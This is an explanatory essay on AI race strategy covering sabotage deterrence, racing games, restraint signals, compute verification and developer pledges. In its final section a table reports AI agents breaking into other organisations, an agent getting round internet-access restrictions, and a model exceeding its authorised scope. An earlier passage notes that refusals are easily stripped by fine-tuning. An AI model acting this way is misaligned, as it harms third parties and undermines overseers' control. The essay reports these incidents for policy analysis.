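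Sabotage may also fail to deter a determined state. Rehman and colleagues note that a state loses about as much by giving up a project voluntarily as by having it sabotaged, so it might as well try. This depends on what sabotage destroys. Suppose that staying level with a rival is worth 100 to a state and dominance is worth 200, and that a state that tries and fails ends up with 80 because it has wasted money on hardware. If sabotage works 90% of the time, trying is worth 0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 200 = 92, so the state holds back. If sabotage works 70% of the time, trying is worth 116, so the state goes ahead. With these values, the threat deters only if sabotage works more than about 83% of the time. If a failed attempt still left the state with 100, the threat would never deter it.

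The saboteur would also have to keep succeeding, since the rival could restart a sabotaged training run. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that some states might race anyway, but argue that MAIM would still be useful because a racing state would have to spend money and time on protecting itself instead of on research.

Another objection is that there are too many targets. According to Mazarr, neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the most advanced projects need huge data centres that give off a lot of heat and are hard to hide, and that a powerful state could cut off the supply of the best chips for months or years. Their reply is more convincing for training a single very large model, which might need only a few sites, than for automated research, which could involve many copies of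 a model running smaller experiments in different places. Cutting off the supply of new chips also wouldn't stop the ones already in use.

### Escalation and the case for resilience

Rehman and colleagues warned that MAIM would create a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Each side would watch the other obsessively for a moment of danger that neither could identify. A state that thought its rival was about to attack its data centres would also have reason to attack first, or to rush to build superintelligence before the attack came.

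Hendrycks and Khoja think this objection blames the proposal for a danger it is meant to reduce. In their view, states that foresee a rival's dominance will consider sabotage whether or not anyone has named the strategy. An agreed escalation ladder would at least let those states start with small steps and talk before taking larger ones. They think Russia, for example, might prefer war if it lost all hope of disrupting or stealing the leading models. Their answer works if states already intend to attack, but if they don't, a public doctrine of sabotage could give them the idea, and their armed forces would begin to prepare for it.

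Mazarr proposes almost the opposite policy, which he calls Resilient Equilibrium. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. Because he does not expect them to trust these promises, he also wants each side to hide, disperse and defend its AI infrastructure, so that an attack would be pointless. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, likewise recommend a more resilient AI industry. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent people.

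A bunker therefore signals aggression under one proposal and adds stability under the other. Mazarr compares protected AI projects to nuclear weapons that can survive a first strike. The comparison works for the computing that a country already relies on for its economy and defence, because an enemy that cannot destroy it has less reason to attack. It works less well for a project still trying to reach superintelligence, because success might overturn the balance between states that survivable nuclear weapons preserve. Protection would be reassuring if AI advances gradually, as Mazarr expects, and alarming if a sudden leap is possible. A government unsure which to expect could protect ordinary services while leaving its largest training projects open to inspection.

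### Models of racing and restraint

Game theorists have studied whether states would hold back from racing to superintelligence without a threat of sabotage. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue that such a race is a trust dilemma, like Rousseau's stag hunt. Each side would rather that both held back, but will race if it expects the other to. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each side does better by racing whatever the other does. They also argue that anyone who favors racing because superintelligence would bring overwhelming power should expect a rival to fight to prevent it, and such a powerful system to be hard to control. According to the Washington Examiner's *Mutually assured malfunction and the new AI cold war*, they also warn that a race would undermine liberal democracy.

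The preprint *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) shows that both descriptions can be right. In its model, two states choose whether to race or pause. Racing brings a 15% risk of catastrophe, a figure based on surveys of experts, and pausing removes the risk but slows a state down. Winning safely is worth 1, and the loss from a catastrophe, C, is a multiple of that.

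A simplified version shows how much depends on C. Suppose the two states are equally capable, losing safely is worth nothing, and a state that races alone wins 90% of the time. If both pause, each has an even chance of eventually winning safely, for an expected payoff of 0.5.

| Cost of catastrophe (C) | Rival pauses: value of pausing | Rival pauses: value of racing | Rival races: value of pausing | Rival races: value of racing |
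|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | **0.63** | −0.04 | **0.28** |
| 5 | **0.50** | 0.09 | −0.58 | **−0.33** |
| 30 | **0.50** | −3.29 | **−3.95** | −4.08 |

With C at 1, each state does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would gain if neither raced. With C at 5, each state wants to do whatever the other does, which is Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma. With C at 30, each state pauses even if its rival races. In this example, the trust dilemma covers values of C from about 2 to 22. If losing safely were worth 0.3, because the winner shared some of the benefits, the trust dilemma would begin at a C of about 1.1.

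Roussel and colleagues also find that the leading state may pause while the weaker one races, because the weaker one sees this as its only chance to overtake. They think a mutual pause is becoming more likely, since experts and the public increasingly fear losing control of AI. But the outcome depends on the value of C that a few leaders believe, and polls are weak evidence of that. In their model, the two states cannot attack each other. Adding sabotage would lower the value of racing while the other state pauses, which could turn a prisoner's dilemma into a trust dilemma, but only if sabotage worked reliably.

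Root (2026) reaches a compatible conclusion through a series of games in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*. When the games include the shared risks of misuse, loss of control and the spread of dangerous AI, rivals could have a reason to cooperate in limiting that spread. These models show which beliefs would make restraint rational, but not whether governments hold them.

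### Why estimates of preventive attack differ

*Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, a RAND study by Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash, sets out the factors that would push a state towards a preventive attack and applies them to AGI. The risk of such an attack depends heavily on what leaders believe AGI will do. According to a RAND abstract reproduced in *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, uncertainty could lead them to attack because they fear the worst, or to hold back because they do not know how large or how close the threat is.

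Perry World House's contributors also disagree about whether uncertainty or speed is the greater danger. Sarah Kreps argues that faster development could make relations more stable. A shorter race would mean less time spent guessing who is ahead, but also less time to agree on inspections.

A rough calculation shows why informed people can disagree widely. Suppose a state would lose 100 if its rival gained a decisive advantage. An attack is worthwhile if it prevents a larger expected loss than it causes the attacker. The expected loss prevented is 100 times the chance that the rival would otherwise gain the advantage, times the chance that the attack would stop it. A leader who puts these chances at 50% and 60% expects an attack to prevent a loss of 30. One who puts them at 10% and 20% expects it to prevent a loss of only 2. If the attacker's expected loss is 1 from covert sabotage, 10 from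 an open cyberattack and 40 from a missile strike, the worried leader would go as far as a cyberattack, the sceptic would stop at covert sabotage, and neither would fire missiles.

Part of the disagreement is therefore about what counts as an attack. When Hendrycks and Khoja call escalation unavoidable if states are rational and do not cooperate, they mean the full range of escalating actions, including covert sabotage. Mazarr considers attacks impractical and very risky, but he is discussing open strikes on another country's territory that could start a war, so both views could be right.

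The rest of the disagreement is about what each government believes. Mazarr reports that neither seems to expect a sudden and decisive shift, and that Chinese experts expect a gradual competition in which using AI matters as much as building the best model. This makes an open attack unlikely for now, but beliefs could change quickly if AI visibly began to improve itself. Import AI, a newsletter about AI research, concluded from Burdette and Demelash's study that researchers who convince leaders that AGI will transform the balance of power may help them prepare for it, but may also make a preventive attack more likely.

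## The proposal that a leading state prove its restraint

Mutual sabotage would protect a leading state's rivals by letting them stop it. The leader could instead try to convince them that they don't need to. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) examine how the United States could credibly promise not to threaten other countries' survival, even if AI gave it a decisive strategic advantage. They call this policy restraint. The United States would have to bind itself not to use its lead to "trample" other states, but it would not have to slow down or give up that lead.

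The policy mainly concerns the US government, but private companies build the most capable American models. Patell and Guest reply that the government could buy what the companies build or take more control over them, and that rivals may assume close links even where none exist. After Google DeepMind's AlphaGo surpassed all human players of the board game Go, Chinese military researchers connected the company's abilities with American state power. The order that led Anthropic to switch off two models in June 2026 made the assumption of close links easier to defend.

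### Why a promise about future power is hard to believe

One of the two obstacles Patell and Guest identify is the power shift problem. The leader may become so powerful that anything it gives up now will matter little to it later. For an economy that produces $30 trillion a year, a deposit of $1 trillion is about 3% of annual output. If AI made the economy ten times larger, the same deposit would be about 0.3%, and a government intent on domination could accept the loss. Concern for its reputation might not restrain the leader either. States usually punish a broken promise by refusing to trust the state that broke it, but a state that dominates all the others may no longer need their trust.

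The type shift problem is that intentions may change. A president who means to respect other countries may lose an election, or may change his mind once domination becomes easy. The closest precedent, American restraint during the atomic monopoly, is weak evidence that restraint would last in that situation, since American planners did not expect an easy victory.

### A game between a leader and its rival

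Patell and Guest adapt Fearon's work on signalling into a game with two players, a leader and a rival.

1. The leader is either restrained or aggressive. It knows which, but the rival knows only the odds. The leader chooses a signal of size m.
2. The rival sees the signal and decides whether to start a preventive war, which costs each side c.
3. If the rival does not attack, the leader gains a decisive strategic advantage and decides whether to dominate the rival. Domination is worth V_D to an aggressive leader and nothing to a restrained one. It costs the rival V_B, which is more than c.

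Suppose that c is 10, V_D is 50 and V_B is 100. Before counting the cost of any signal, the payoffs are:

| | Restrained leader | Aggressive leader | Rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rival starts a preventive war | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| Peace, and the leader does not use its advantage | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Peace, and the leader dominates the rival | 0 | 50 | −100 |

Both types of leader want to avoid the war, so both want to look restrained. Whether a signal helps tell them apart depends on who bears its costs and when. Fearon distinguished sunk costs from tied hands, and Patell and Guest use Quek's longer list, which adds instalment costs and reducible costs.

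| | Who pays, and when | Example | Smallest cost that restrains an aggressive leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tying hands** | Only a leader that breaks its promise | A public pledge to respect sovereignty | 50 |
| **Sunk costs** | Every leader, now | Building facilities to test AI systems | None is large enough |
| **Instalment costs** | Every leader, later | Paying each year for a system that accounts for AI chips | None is large enough |
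| **Reducible costs** | Every leader, now, with a refund for keeping the promise | Leaving valuable assets with a third party | 50 |

**Sunk costs** fail to prove restraint because an aggressive leader will always copy them. A restrained leader will spend up to 10 to avoid a war in which it would lose 10. An aggressive leader will spend up to 60, because peace saves it the same loss and also gives it the chance to gain 50, so it will match any amount a restrained leader would spend. Spending 30 would be evidence of aggression, since only an aggressive leader would find it worthwhile.

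Gorbachev's success with unilateral cuts only seems to contradict this, because he withdrew tanks and bridging units that an attacker would have needed, whereas a sunk cost in the game leaves the leader just as able to dominate. Instalment costs have the same weakness, because the leader incurs them whether or not it keeps its word.

**Tying hands** can work only if the penalty m is at least as large as V_D. With a penalty of 30, an aggressive leader would make the promise, wait for its advantage, break the promise and still come out 20 ahead. With a penalty of 50 or more, it gains nothing by breaking its word. Both types of leader make the promise, so the rival still can't tell which type it faces, but it can rely on the promise from either.

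The signal separates the two types only if an aggressive leader prefers war now to making the promise. Patell and Guest show that this can happen if an aggressive leader also fears a loss, r, from leaving its advantage unused, for instance because the rival might catch up and become a threat. The signal then separates the types if r is at least c and m is at least V_D + c. If r is 15 and m is 60, an aggressive leader that made the promise would end up with −10 by breaking it or −15 by keeping it. War now also gives it −10, so it has no reason to promise. These are strong assumptions, and the penalty of 60 is larger than the 50 that would restrain both types without the extra fear.

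**Reducible costs** have the same threshold of 50. The leader hands over a valuable deposit in advance, so the penalty does not depend on voters or foreign governments being willing to impose it later. One drawback is that, in the model, the leader also loses the deposit if the rival attacks anyway.

CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, applied the same four categories to AI in 2023 and counted sustained verification of AI systems as an instalment cost. In Patell and Guest's game, the inspectors' findings might reassure other players, but the expense of verification would not.

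### Why uncertainty makes reassurance easier

The example so far assumes the rival is certain that the leader will gain a decisive advantage. In that case, the rival loses 100 if it stays at peace and the leader turns out to be aggressive, and 10 if it goes to war, so it attacks if it thinks the chance of aggression is above 10%. Few governments could convince a wary rival that the chance is that low.

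A rival that doubts the leader will gain the advantage will tolerate a much higher probability of aggression. If it thinks the leader has only a 15% chance of gaining the advantage, the expected loss from peace is 15 (0.15 × 100) times the probability of aggression. That exceeds 10 only if aggression is more than about 67% likely.

| Rival's estimate that the leader will gain a decisive advantage | Rival attacks if it thinks aggression more likely than |
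|---|---|
| 100% | 10% |
| 50% | 20% |
| 25% | 40% |
| 15% | 67% |
| 10% or less | It never attacks |

Patell and Guest think restraint is more practical than the hardest version of the problem suggests. Real governments doubt that AI could bring a decisive advantage and that the United States would be the one to get it. They may also expect any advantage to be temporary, in which case the promise of restraint only has to last until they catch up. The game also assumes that a preventive war would certainly stop the leader. If such a war would work only 60% of the time, even a rival that was sure the leader would gain the advantage wouldn't attack until it thought the leader was about 17% likely to turn aggressive.

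Uncertainty may not keep helping, though. Suppose a rival thinks the leader is 30% likely to be aggressive. It does not attack while it puts the advantage at 15%, but it does if a breakthrough raises that estimate to 50%, even though its opinion of the leader has not changed. The United States would have to reassure its rivals further as its AI improved.

This is harder because the leader's intentions can change. In their last appendix, Patell and Guest suppose that a signal has convinced the rival that the leader is restrained, but that a restrained leader has probability p of turning aggressive before it gains the advantage. The rival holds back only if p is at most c/V_B, which is 10% here. If each American election had a 5% chance of producing a permanently aggressive government, the cumulative chance would pass 10% at the third election.

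The appendix leaves out the important qualification that a restrained leader turning aggressive does not matter if the penalty is already large enough to restrain an aggressive leader. The danger is a future leader who values domination more than anyone expected when the penalty was set.

### Removing the option to attack

A leading state could avoid the problem of setting the penalty by making domination impossible. Patell and Guest call such measures foreclosure guarantees. The United States could guarantee that its AI systems lack the abilities that domination would require, such as designing revolutionary weapons. Or it could let them have these abilities but guarantee that they would refuse to use them, even if the president asked.

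Nobody knows how to give either guarantee. Users regularly get AI models to do things their developers tried to prevent, and anyone who has a model's weights can cheaply train it to stop refusing. Dangerous abilities also tend to come with general ones. An AI that refuses to design a missile might still invent a better material for building one, and a ban broad enough to prevent this would also rule out a lot of useful science.

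Even a perfect guarantee for today's models might not cover the next ones, which AI will help to build. Patell and Guest suggest that each model could refuse to help build a successor unless the successor carried the same guarantee. They point out that this would be difficult and dangerous. Developers rely on being able to correct mistakes in a model's goals, and the same method could lock in bad principles as easily as good ones.

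### Measures the United States could start on soon

Since no single measure would be enough, Patell and Guest recommend combining several.

Private diplomatic assurances prove little because they are easy to give, but regular meetings still have some value. The rival can use them to judge whether American aims seem to be changing, and the United States can find out whether its other measures are working. American officials can also emphasise uses of AI that would benefit the rival, such as curing diseases.

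**Sovereignty rules in model specifications.** A model specification describes how a developer wants its AI to behave. American developers could add a rule that their models respect other countries' sovereignty, as the United States has already promised to do in the UN Charter. Patell and Guest think this would be a useful signal even if Americans could easily get around the rule. That seems optimistic, since an aggressive government could publish the same rule and train a private copy of the model without it. The rule would be a stronger signal if removing it required a public process and an audit.

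Devices attached to AI chips could in principle stop anyone from using the chips to build models with certain abilities. Their designers estimate that the technology could take several years to develop. The devices also would not solve the problem of an AI that invents a better missile material.

The president could appoint officials with a record of restraint, and Congress could demand more say over the use of force. A law giving Congress that say would be hard to draft. A 2014 bill would have required the president to consult Congress about combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, but an attack by AI-designed weapons might involve no troops and be over in an hour. Covert action is another gap, because the president can sometimes limit disclosure of an operation to eight members of Congress.

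Patell and Guest also want closer oversight of Special Access Programs, the Pentagon's most secret weapons projects. The defence secretary can restrict information about some of them to a few legislators, and Congress could forbid this for weapons that AI helped to design. But a foreign government might conclude from such a law that the United States expected to have these weapons soon.

### Escrow, conditional weapons and automatic penalties

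Three other, more drastic measures could constrain a leading state more tightly. Patell and Guest do not expect the United States to accept them today, and they are not sure that it should.

In an escrow arrangement, the United States would deposit something valuable with a third party and lose it if it broke its promise. If the deposit were returned on a fixed date, an aggressive government could wait until then to break the promise. Patell and Guest therefore suggest AI chips as the deposit. The United States could keep a large number of them in a country it did not control and use them remotely and indefinitely. If it attacked someone, the host country could seize or destroy the chips. A dominant United States might try to recover them by force, but it would have to do so at the same time as it attacked its rival. It could also build enough chips at home beforehand that it no longer needed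 the deposit.

Conditional weapons, which Patell and Guest call active shields, would fire only after detecting an attack. Permissive action links, the locks on nuclear weapons, are a partial precedent, but they stop only unauthorised people from firing the weapons, not the government. A conditional weapon would also have to stop its own government from firing it without an attack, even if the government fed it false evidence of one. And it would have to detect a real attack that an enemy tried to hide. Patell and Guest think it would be easier to build weapons that switch off outside a permitted area, because such a weapon only has to determine its own location. That could suit a drone that patrols a border. But a nuclear missile that could not enter the enemy's airspace would be useless for retaliation, so it would not deter anyone.

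Missile interceptors already behave like conditional weapons, since they fire only at incoming missiles, yet they can still make a first strike more attractive. Restricting when a weapon can fire therefore does not remove all of the danger. Patell and Guest accept that, to reassure anyone, conditional weapons would have to make up a large share of the American arsenal and be hard to combine with the rest of it.

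Automatic penalties would instead take effect after an attack began. If sensors detected an American first strike, a switch might cut power to American military data centres. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran had a similar provision, which would restore UN sanctions unless the Security Council voted to stop them. When Britain, France and Germany triggered it in 2025, Russia and China refused to recognise the result. A mechanical switch would not depend on governments agreeing, but an enemy that could fake evidence of an American first strike could shut down the data centres just before attacking.

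### What a rival could check in 2026

*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) points out that whether states can reach an agreement may depend on whether they can check each other's compliance. Restraint may also depend on whether other states can verify it, even though one state could adopt it alone.

| Measure | What the rival would need to check | How feasible this was in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
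| Diplomacy | Whether officials mean what they say | Only by watching what they do |
| Sovereignty rules | That every model in use follows them, including secret ones | The published rules are easy to read, but nobody can yet prove that all models follow them |
| Hardware limits | That all advanced chips carry the device and nobody has tampered with it | The device does not exist yet |
| Institutional checks | That the government obeys its own laws in secret programmes | The laws are public, but compliance is mostly hidden |
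| Escrow | That the chips are there and the leader could not easily replace them | Counting the deposit is easy, but finding every replacement is not |
| Conditional weapons and automatic penalties | That the trigger works and the leader has no equivalent weapons or data centres without it | Unproven |

Several of these checks require the leader to prove that something does not exist, which is harder than letting inspectors count missiles. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of an earlier report says that a verifier benefits from knowing where AI chips are, how people use them, and what the resulting AIs can do.

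Finding large data centres is the most advanced of these. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, cite a test in which software searching satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones. Ten megawatts can run about 10,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. A site with 1,000 of these chips has cooling equipment much like a hospital's or a supermarket's, and one with 100 fits in a shipping container.

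Ownership records help fill the gap. Researchers have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the others, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. They conclude that nobody could rule out a deliberately hidden site with the equivalent of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. They note that intelligence agencies may be able to find more than public researchers can.

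Methods for checking what a known data centre does are still being designed. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes six layers of checks, some on the chips, others elsewhere in the data centre, and others that rely on people such as whistleblowers. Devices on the chips have a particular weakness, because each side might suspect the other of tampering with them during manufacture.

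*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way round this. Taps on every cable into and out of a data centre would record cryptographic hashes of all the traffic. The inspecting country would see only the hashes, but it could later pick some at random and require the operator to submit the original data to a secure facility, which would check that the data matched the declared work. If the operator had misreported one record in a thousand, 3,200 random checks would have about a 96% chance of finding at least one of the false records. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. But their design could not detect an undeclared data centre, and it relies on other inspectors to make sure no cable or transmitter bypasses the taps.

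Research is even harder to monitor. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 possible methods, from rewards for whistleblowers to AI systems that review developers' code, but some are not ready for use. The paper cites a finding that about half of the new techniques behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 needed less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size.

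A policy of restraint would not ban research, so it could tolerate some of this secrecy. But training a model to stop refusing requests also takes little computing power, so inspectors could approve the official version of a model and miss an altered copy. Using that copy to design and test weapons on a large scale would probably take far more chips. Inspectors would therefore do better to watch how large data centres are used than to search for every altered copy.

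Amodo's newsletter post *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* calls for many more teams to work on verification and compares the task to monitoring nuclear tests. In 1988, American and Soviet scientists measured explosions at each other's test sites to settle how well their methods worked. A similar joint trial at a data centre could show whether the taps work, but not what a government would later ask its AI to do.

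A joint pause in AI development would avoid the need to trust a dominant state but would depend even more on verification. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a leader and a follower that starts six months behind. If only the leader paused, the follower would catch up in 12 months. If both paused, computing power would keep growing, so a follower that began to cheat after two years could catch up in less than six months. The longer the pause lasted, the less time the leader would have to notice cheating and respond. In Gan's illustrative example, both countries have reason to keep the agreement for about 19 months, or about 32 if monitoring costs half as much. If monitoring costs twice as much, they have no reason to start.

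### Mazarr's alternative

Mazarr published his Resilient Equilibrium proposal in the same month as *Demonstrating Restraint*. Under his plan, the United States and China would promise not to attack each other's AI projects and would show restraint in how they used new AI capabilities. The United States would also gather as much intelligence as it could about AI progress in China and elsewhere, keep investing so that it did not fall far behind, and prepare its whole society for attacks and accidents involving AI. Mazarr considers this last part the most important.

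Because he expects gradual progress, he worries less about one state suddenly dominating the others than about a growing number of separate dangers, such as terrorists using AI to design a pathogen. Many of these would threaten China as much as the United States, so the two could cooperate against them without first settling whether either could be trusted with overwhelming power.

In terms of Patell and Guest's game, resilience makes domination less likely to succeed and less harmful if it does. If China's preparations cut its loss from domination from 100 to 40, it would attack only if it thought American aggression was more than 25% likely, even if it were certain that the United States had the advantage. China could make these preparations without believing anything the United States said. But a state that is hard to dominate may also be harder to deter from attacking others.

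The two proposals conflict over secrecy. Hiding and dispersing AI infrastructure, as Mazarr recommends, would undermine Patell and Guest's strongest guarantees, which work only if rivals can be confident that there are no secret AI systems. If the United States split its computing among many sites below 10 megawatts, it would protect itself from attack, but the sites would be too small for satellites to find reliably. It could reduce the conflict by declaring how many chips it had and letting inspectors sample them, without publishing all their locations.

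### Whether restraint concedes too much

Some Americans would object that their country should not make concessions to its adversaries, especially by giving up options it might need. Patell and Guest reply that restraint is meant to benefit the United States. A preventive war with China would be extremely costly even if the United States won, so giving up the ability to overwhelm China is worthwhile if it makes that war sufficiently less likely. They point out that during the Cold War the United States sometimes designed its nuclear forces for stability rather than for the best chance of winning.

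The reply is convincing about the promise, since a country that has no wish to destroy another loses little by sincerely promising not to. It is less convincing about the measures that would make the promise credible. Conditional weapons might fail to fire in a real attack, and a country that held American chips could threaten to seize them over an unrelated dispute. Patell and Guest themselves warn that once the United States could bind itself, adversaries might press it to make less reasonable commitments. If a preventive attack is as unlikely as Mazarr thinks, taking these risks would add very little safety.

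The less demanding measures are easier to defend, but they leave the United States much freedom. Patell and Guest define restraint as ruling out only threats to another state's survival. The United States could still use superior AI to get its way over trade or Taiwan, so China would have reason to fear an American lead even if it fully believed the promise.

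## AI developers, their rivals and their governments, 2018-2026

If a government promised restraint over AI, its promise would cover technology that private companies build. Those companies race one another, and each has reason to fear that it will lose the lead if it is cautious. Between 2018 and 2026, several of them promised to stop, slow down or let outsiders check their work. Rival developers had to decide whether to believe these promises, and foreign governments had to decide whether the companies were separate from the American state.

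### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team starts with a capability, c, a random number between 0 and µ. It then chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s builds its AI first. That AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, so only the winner's choice of safety affects the risk.

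A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards that rival. At e = 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. The higher the maximum capability, µ, the more capability matters compared with risk-taking. Dropping all precautions adds one point to a team's score in the race, which is a lot if µ is 1 and very little if µ is 10.

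Suppose there are two teams, e is 1, µ is 2, and both teams know both capabilities. A leader that is 0.3 ahead can keep its lead with a safety level of at most 0.3, because at any higher level the other team could overtake it by abandoning its precautions. At a safety level of 0.3, the risk of disaster is 70%. A leader that is at least 1 ahead can be completely safe. Averaged over all the capabilities the teams might have, the risk is 42%.

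If each team knows only its own capability, the average risk falls to 33%. If neither team knows even its own capability, the risk falls to zero, because cutting precautions would not improve a team's chance of winning enough to justify the danger. The table applies the same formulas to other cases, changing one thing at a time.

| Risk of disaster | Teams know no capabilities | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows them all |
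|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Enmity of 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| µ of 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that more knowledge never makes the race safer in these examples. They suggest that teams merge or build trust, and in some situations keep their progress secret, though they admit that secrecy makes trust harder to build.

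At least one developer has sped up because it learned what a rival was doing. According to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic vs. OpenAI*, OpenAI heard in late 2022 that Anthropic was working on a chatbot. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, immediately told employees to fast-track a competing product, and OpenAI released ChatGPT two weeks later. The account comes from four unnamed people, and it is evidence that OpenAI hurried, but not necessarily that it gave up safety.

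### When information helps

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, add luck. Two states compete, and if k is a state's capability minus its safety, state 1 wins with probability

exp(mk₁) / (exp(mk₁) + exp(mk₂))

Here m is the decisiveness of the race, meaning how much a small lead raises the chance of winning. A state that is 0.1 ahead wins 55% of the time if m is 2, 65% if m is 6 and 99% if m is 50.

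When states learn each other's capabilities, they compete less if they find they are far apart, but both cut safety if they find they are close. Emery-Xu and colleagues show that the harm from this knowledge outweighs the benefit only when the race is highly decisive. In the example they plot, this happens when m, the measure of decisiveness, is above about 6. Below that, it is safer for capabilities to be public than for each state to know only its own. They cite the missile gap as a case where secrecy caused the damage.

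They also find that a race becomes more dangerous if the loser can cause a disaster too. Each state then gets less protection from its own precautions, so it takes fewer. AI development seems closer to this than to a race with a single winner, because a developer in second place still trains and releases powerful models.

On 30 November 2026 OpenAI disclosed how its models had improved on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* describes the disclosure as a step towards a shared measure of AI progress, taken even though the information is competitively sensitive. Whether such openness makes the race safer depends on how decisive developers think winning would be. It should help if they expect to keep overtaking each other every few months. But if they think the first company to automate AI research will leave the rest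 behind, learning that a rival is close could make them cut corners.

### Promises to stop

A developer that wants its rivals to slow down has to convince them that it won't exploit their caution. Rivals can judge a signal of this intent by what the developer gave up to send it and whether a less cautious company would have sent it too.

OpenAI's 2018 charter promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start assisting it. A typical trigger would be the project having a better-than-even chance of success within two years. OpenAI cited this clause in *Planning for AGI and beyond* as one way it had tried to align its incentives with a good outcome.

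OpenAI gave up nothing by writing the clause in its charter, and a reckless company could have written it too. OpenAI decides whether a rival is safety-conscious and close to AGI, so it can always conclude that the conditions are unmet. The charter was still on its website in June 2026, but *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), a newer statement, leaves the clause out. It says only that OpenAI expects periods when it will need to collaborate with governments and other AGI efforts before going further.

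Anthropic made a stronger promise in 2023. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it requires for more dangerous models, committed it to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities, even if its rivals kept going. Keeping that pledge could have been very expensive. Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge. Semafor and the newsletter Transformer reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped alone, the ones with the weakest protections would set the pace.

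That argument is reasonable, and the hunter in Rousseau's story justifies chasing the rabbit the same way, but it was just as true in 2023, when Anthropic made the pledge. Rivals learned that Anthropic could withdraw a public commitment as the race tightened and lose little except some goodwill. In terms of Patell and Guest's game, Anthropic had tied its hands, but the penalty for breaking the pledge was too small to make Anthropic keep it.

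Developers have since preferred conditional promises. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on a personal blog, describes an earlier Anthropic pledge to slow down if every rival did the same, and objects that Anthropic will never have to keep it because one of them will refuse. This is a little harsh, because a conditional promise could work if developers could see what their rivals were doing, as it could for hunters agreeing to wait for the stag. Without verification, though, a company that doesn't intend to slow down can safely make the same promise. The "Pacing the Frontier" letter of July 2026 has a similar weakness as a signal between developers, since signing it does not delay a training run.

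### Pauses after incidents, and one without

In the second half of 2026, developers stopped some of their work. They announced most of these decisions themselves, but the *Wall Street Journal* first reported the one about OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra.

| 2026 | What the developer held back | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|
| August, OpenAI | Two weeks of some training for its latest models, and its largest planned run until 28 August | Its AI agents had broken into another company |
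| August, Anthropic | Outside cyber tests and some higher-risk training, for several weeks | Its models had broken into three organisations |
| September, OpenAI | Training, testing and tool use for its most capable models | An agent had got round restrictions on its internet access |
| September, OpenAI | The planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | In internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope |
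| November, Anthropic | The start of training for its next model, by at least six weeks | No incident, according to Anthropic |

OpenAI says that its September pause came "at a real competitive cost", which is plausible. But a company whose systems have just broken into someone else's network has to worry about lawsuits, regulators and customers, whatever it thinks about safety. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 50% chance that a developer is cautious. If 90% of cautious developers and 70% of less cautious ones would pause after such an incident, a pause raises the rival's estimate only to 56%. If 30% of cautious developers and 5% of the others would pause without an incident, such a pause raises the estimate from 50% to 86%.

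Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra is somewhat better evidence of caution. OpenAI found the problem in its own tests, and a less careful company might have released the model anyway. However, OpenAI may also have had other motives, since it was already under scrutiny for earlier incidents and a model that exceeds its instructions is a bad product.

Anthropic's delay is the only one in the table that was not prompted by an incident. In September, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for slower progress. In November, he announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. An Associated Press story published by WPXI, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, quotes him as saying that the aim was "to hold ourselves to a higher standard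 of safety". He called the six-week delay substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks would be nearly half of a three-month lead.

Rivals can't check any of this. As Tech Trenches points out, nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule, and Anthropic decides when its safety work is good enough to continue. The best evidence of the delay is the prospectus that Anthropic filed on 26 October, before it sold shares to the public. It said that Anthropic had recently delayed pretraining by more than a month to protect its model weights from theft, and listed losing ground to competitors as a risk. The prospectus is more credible than an essay because a false statement in it could bring legal penalties. But the stated reason makes the disclosure less informative, because any company would want to stop thieves from copying its most valuable asset.

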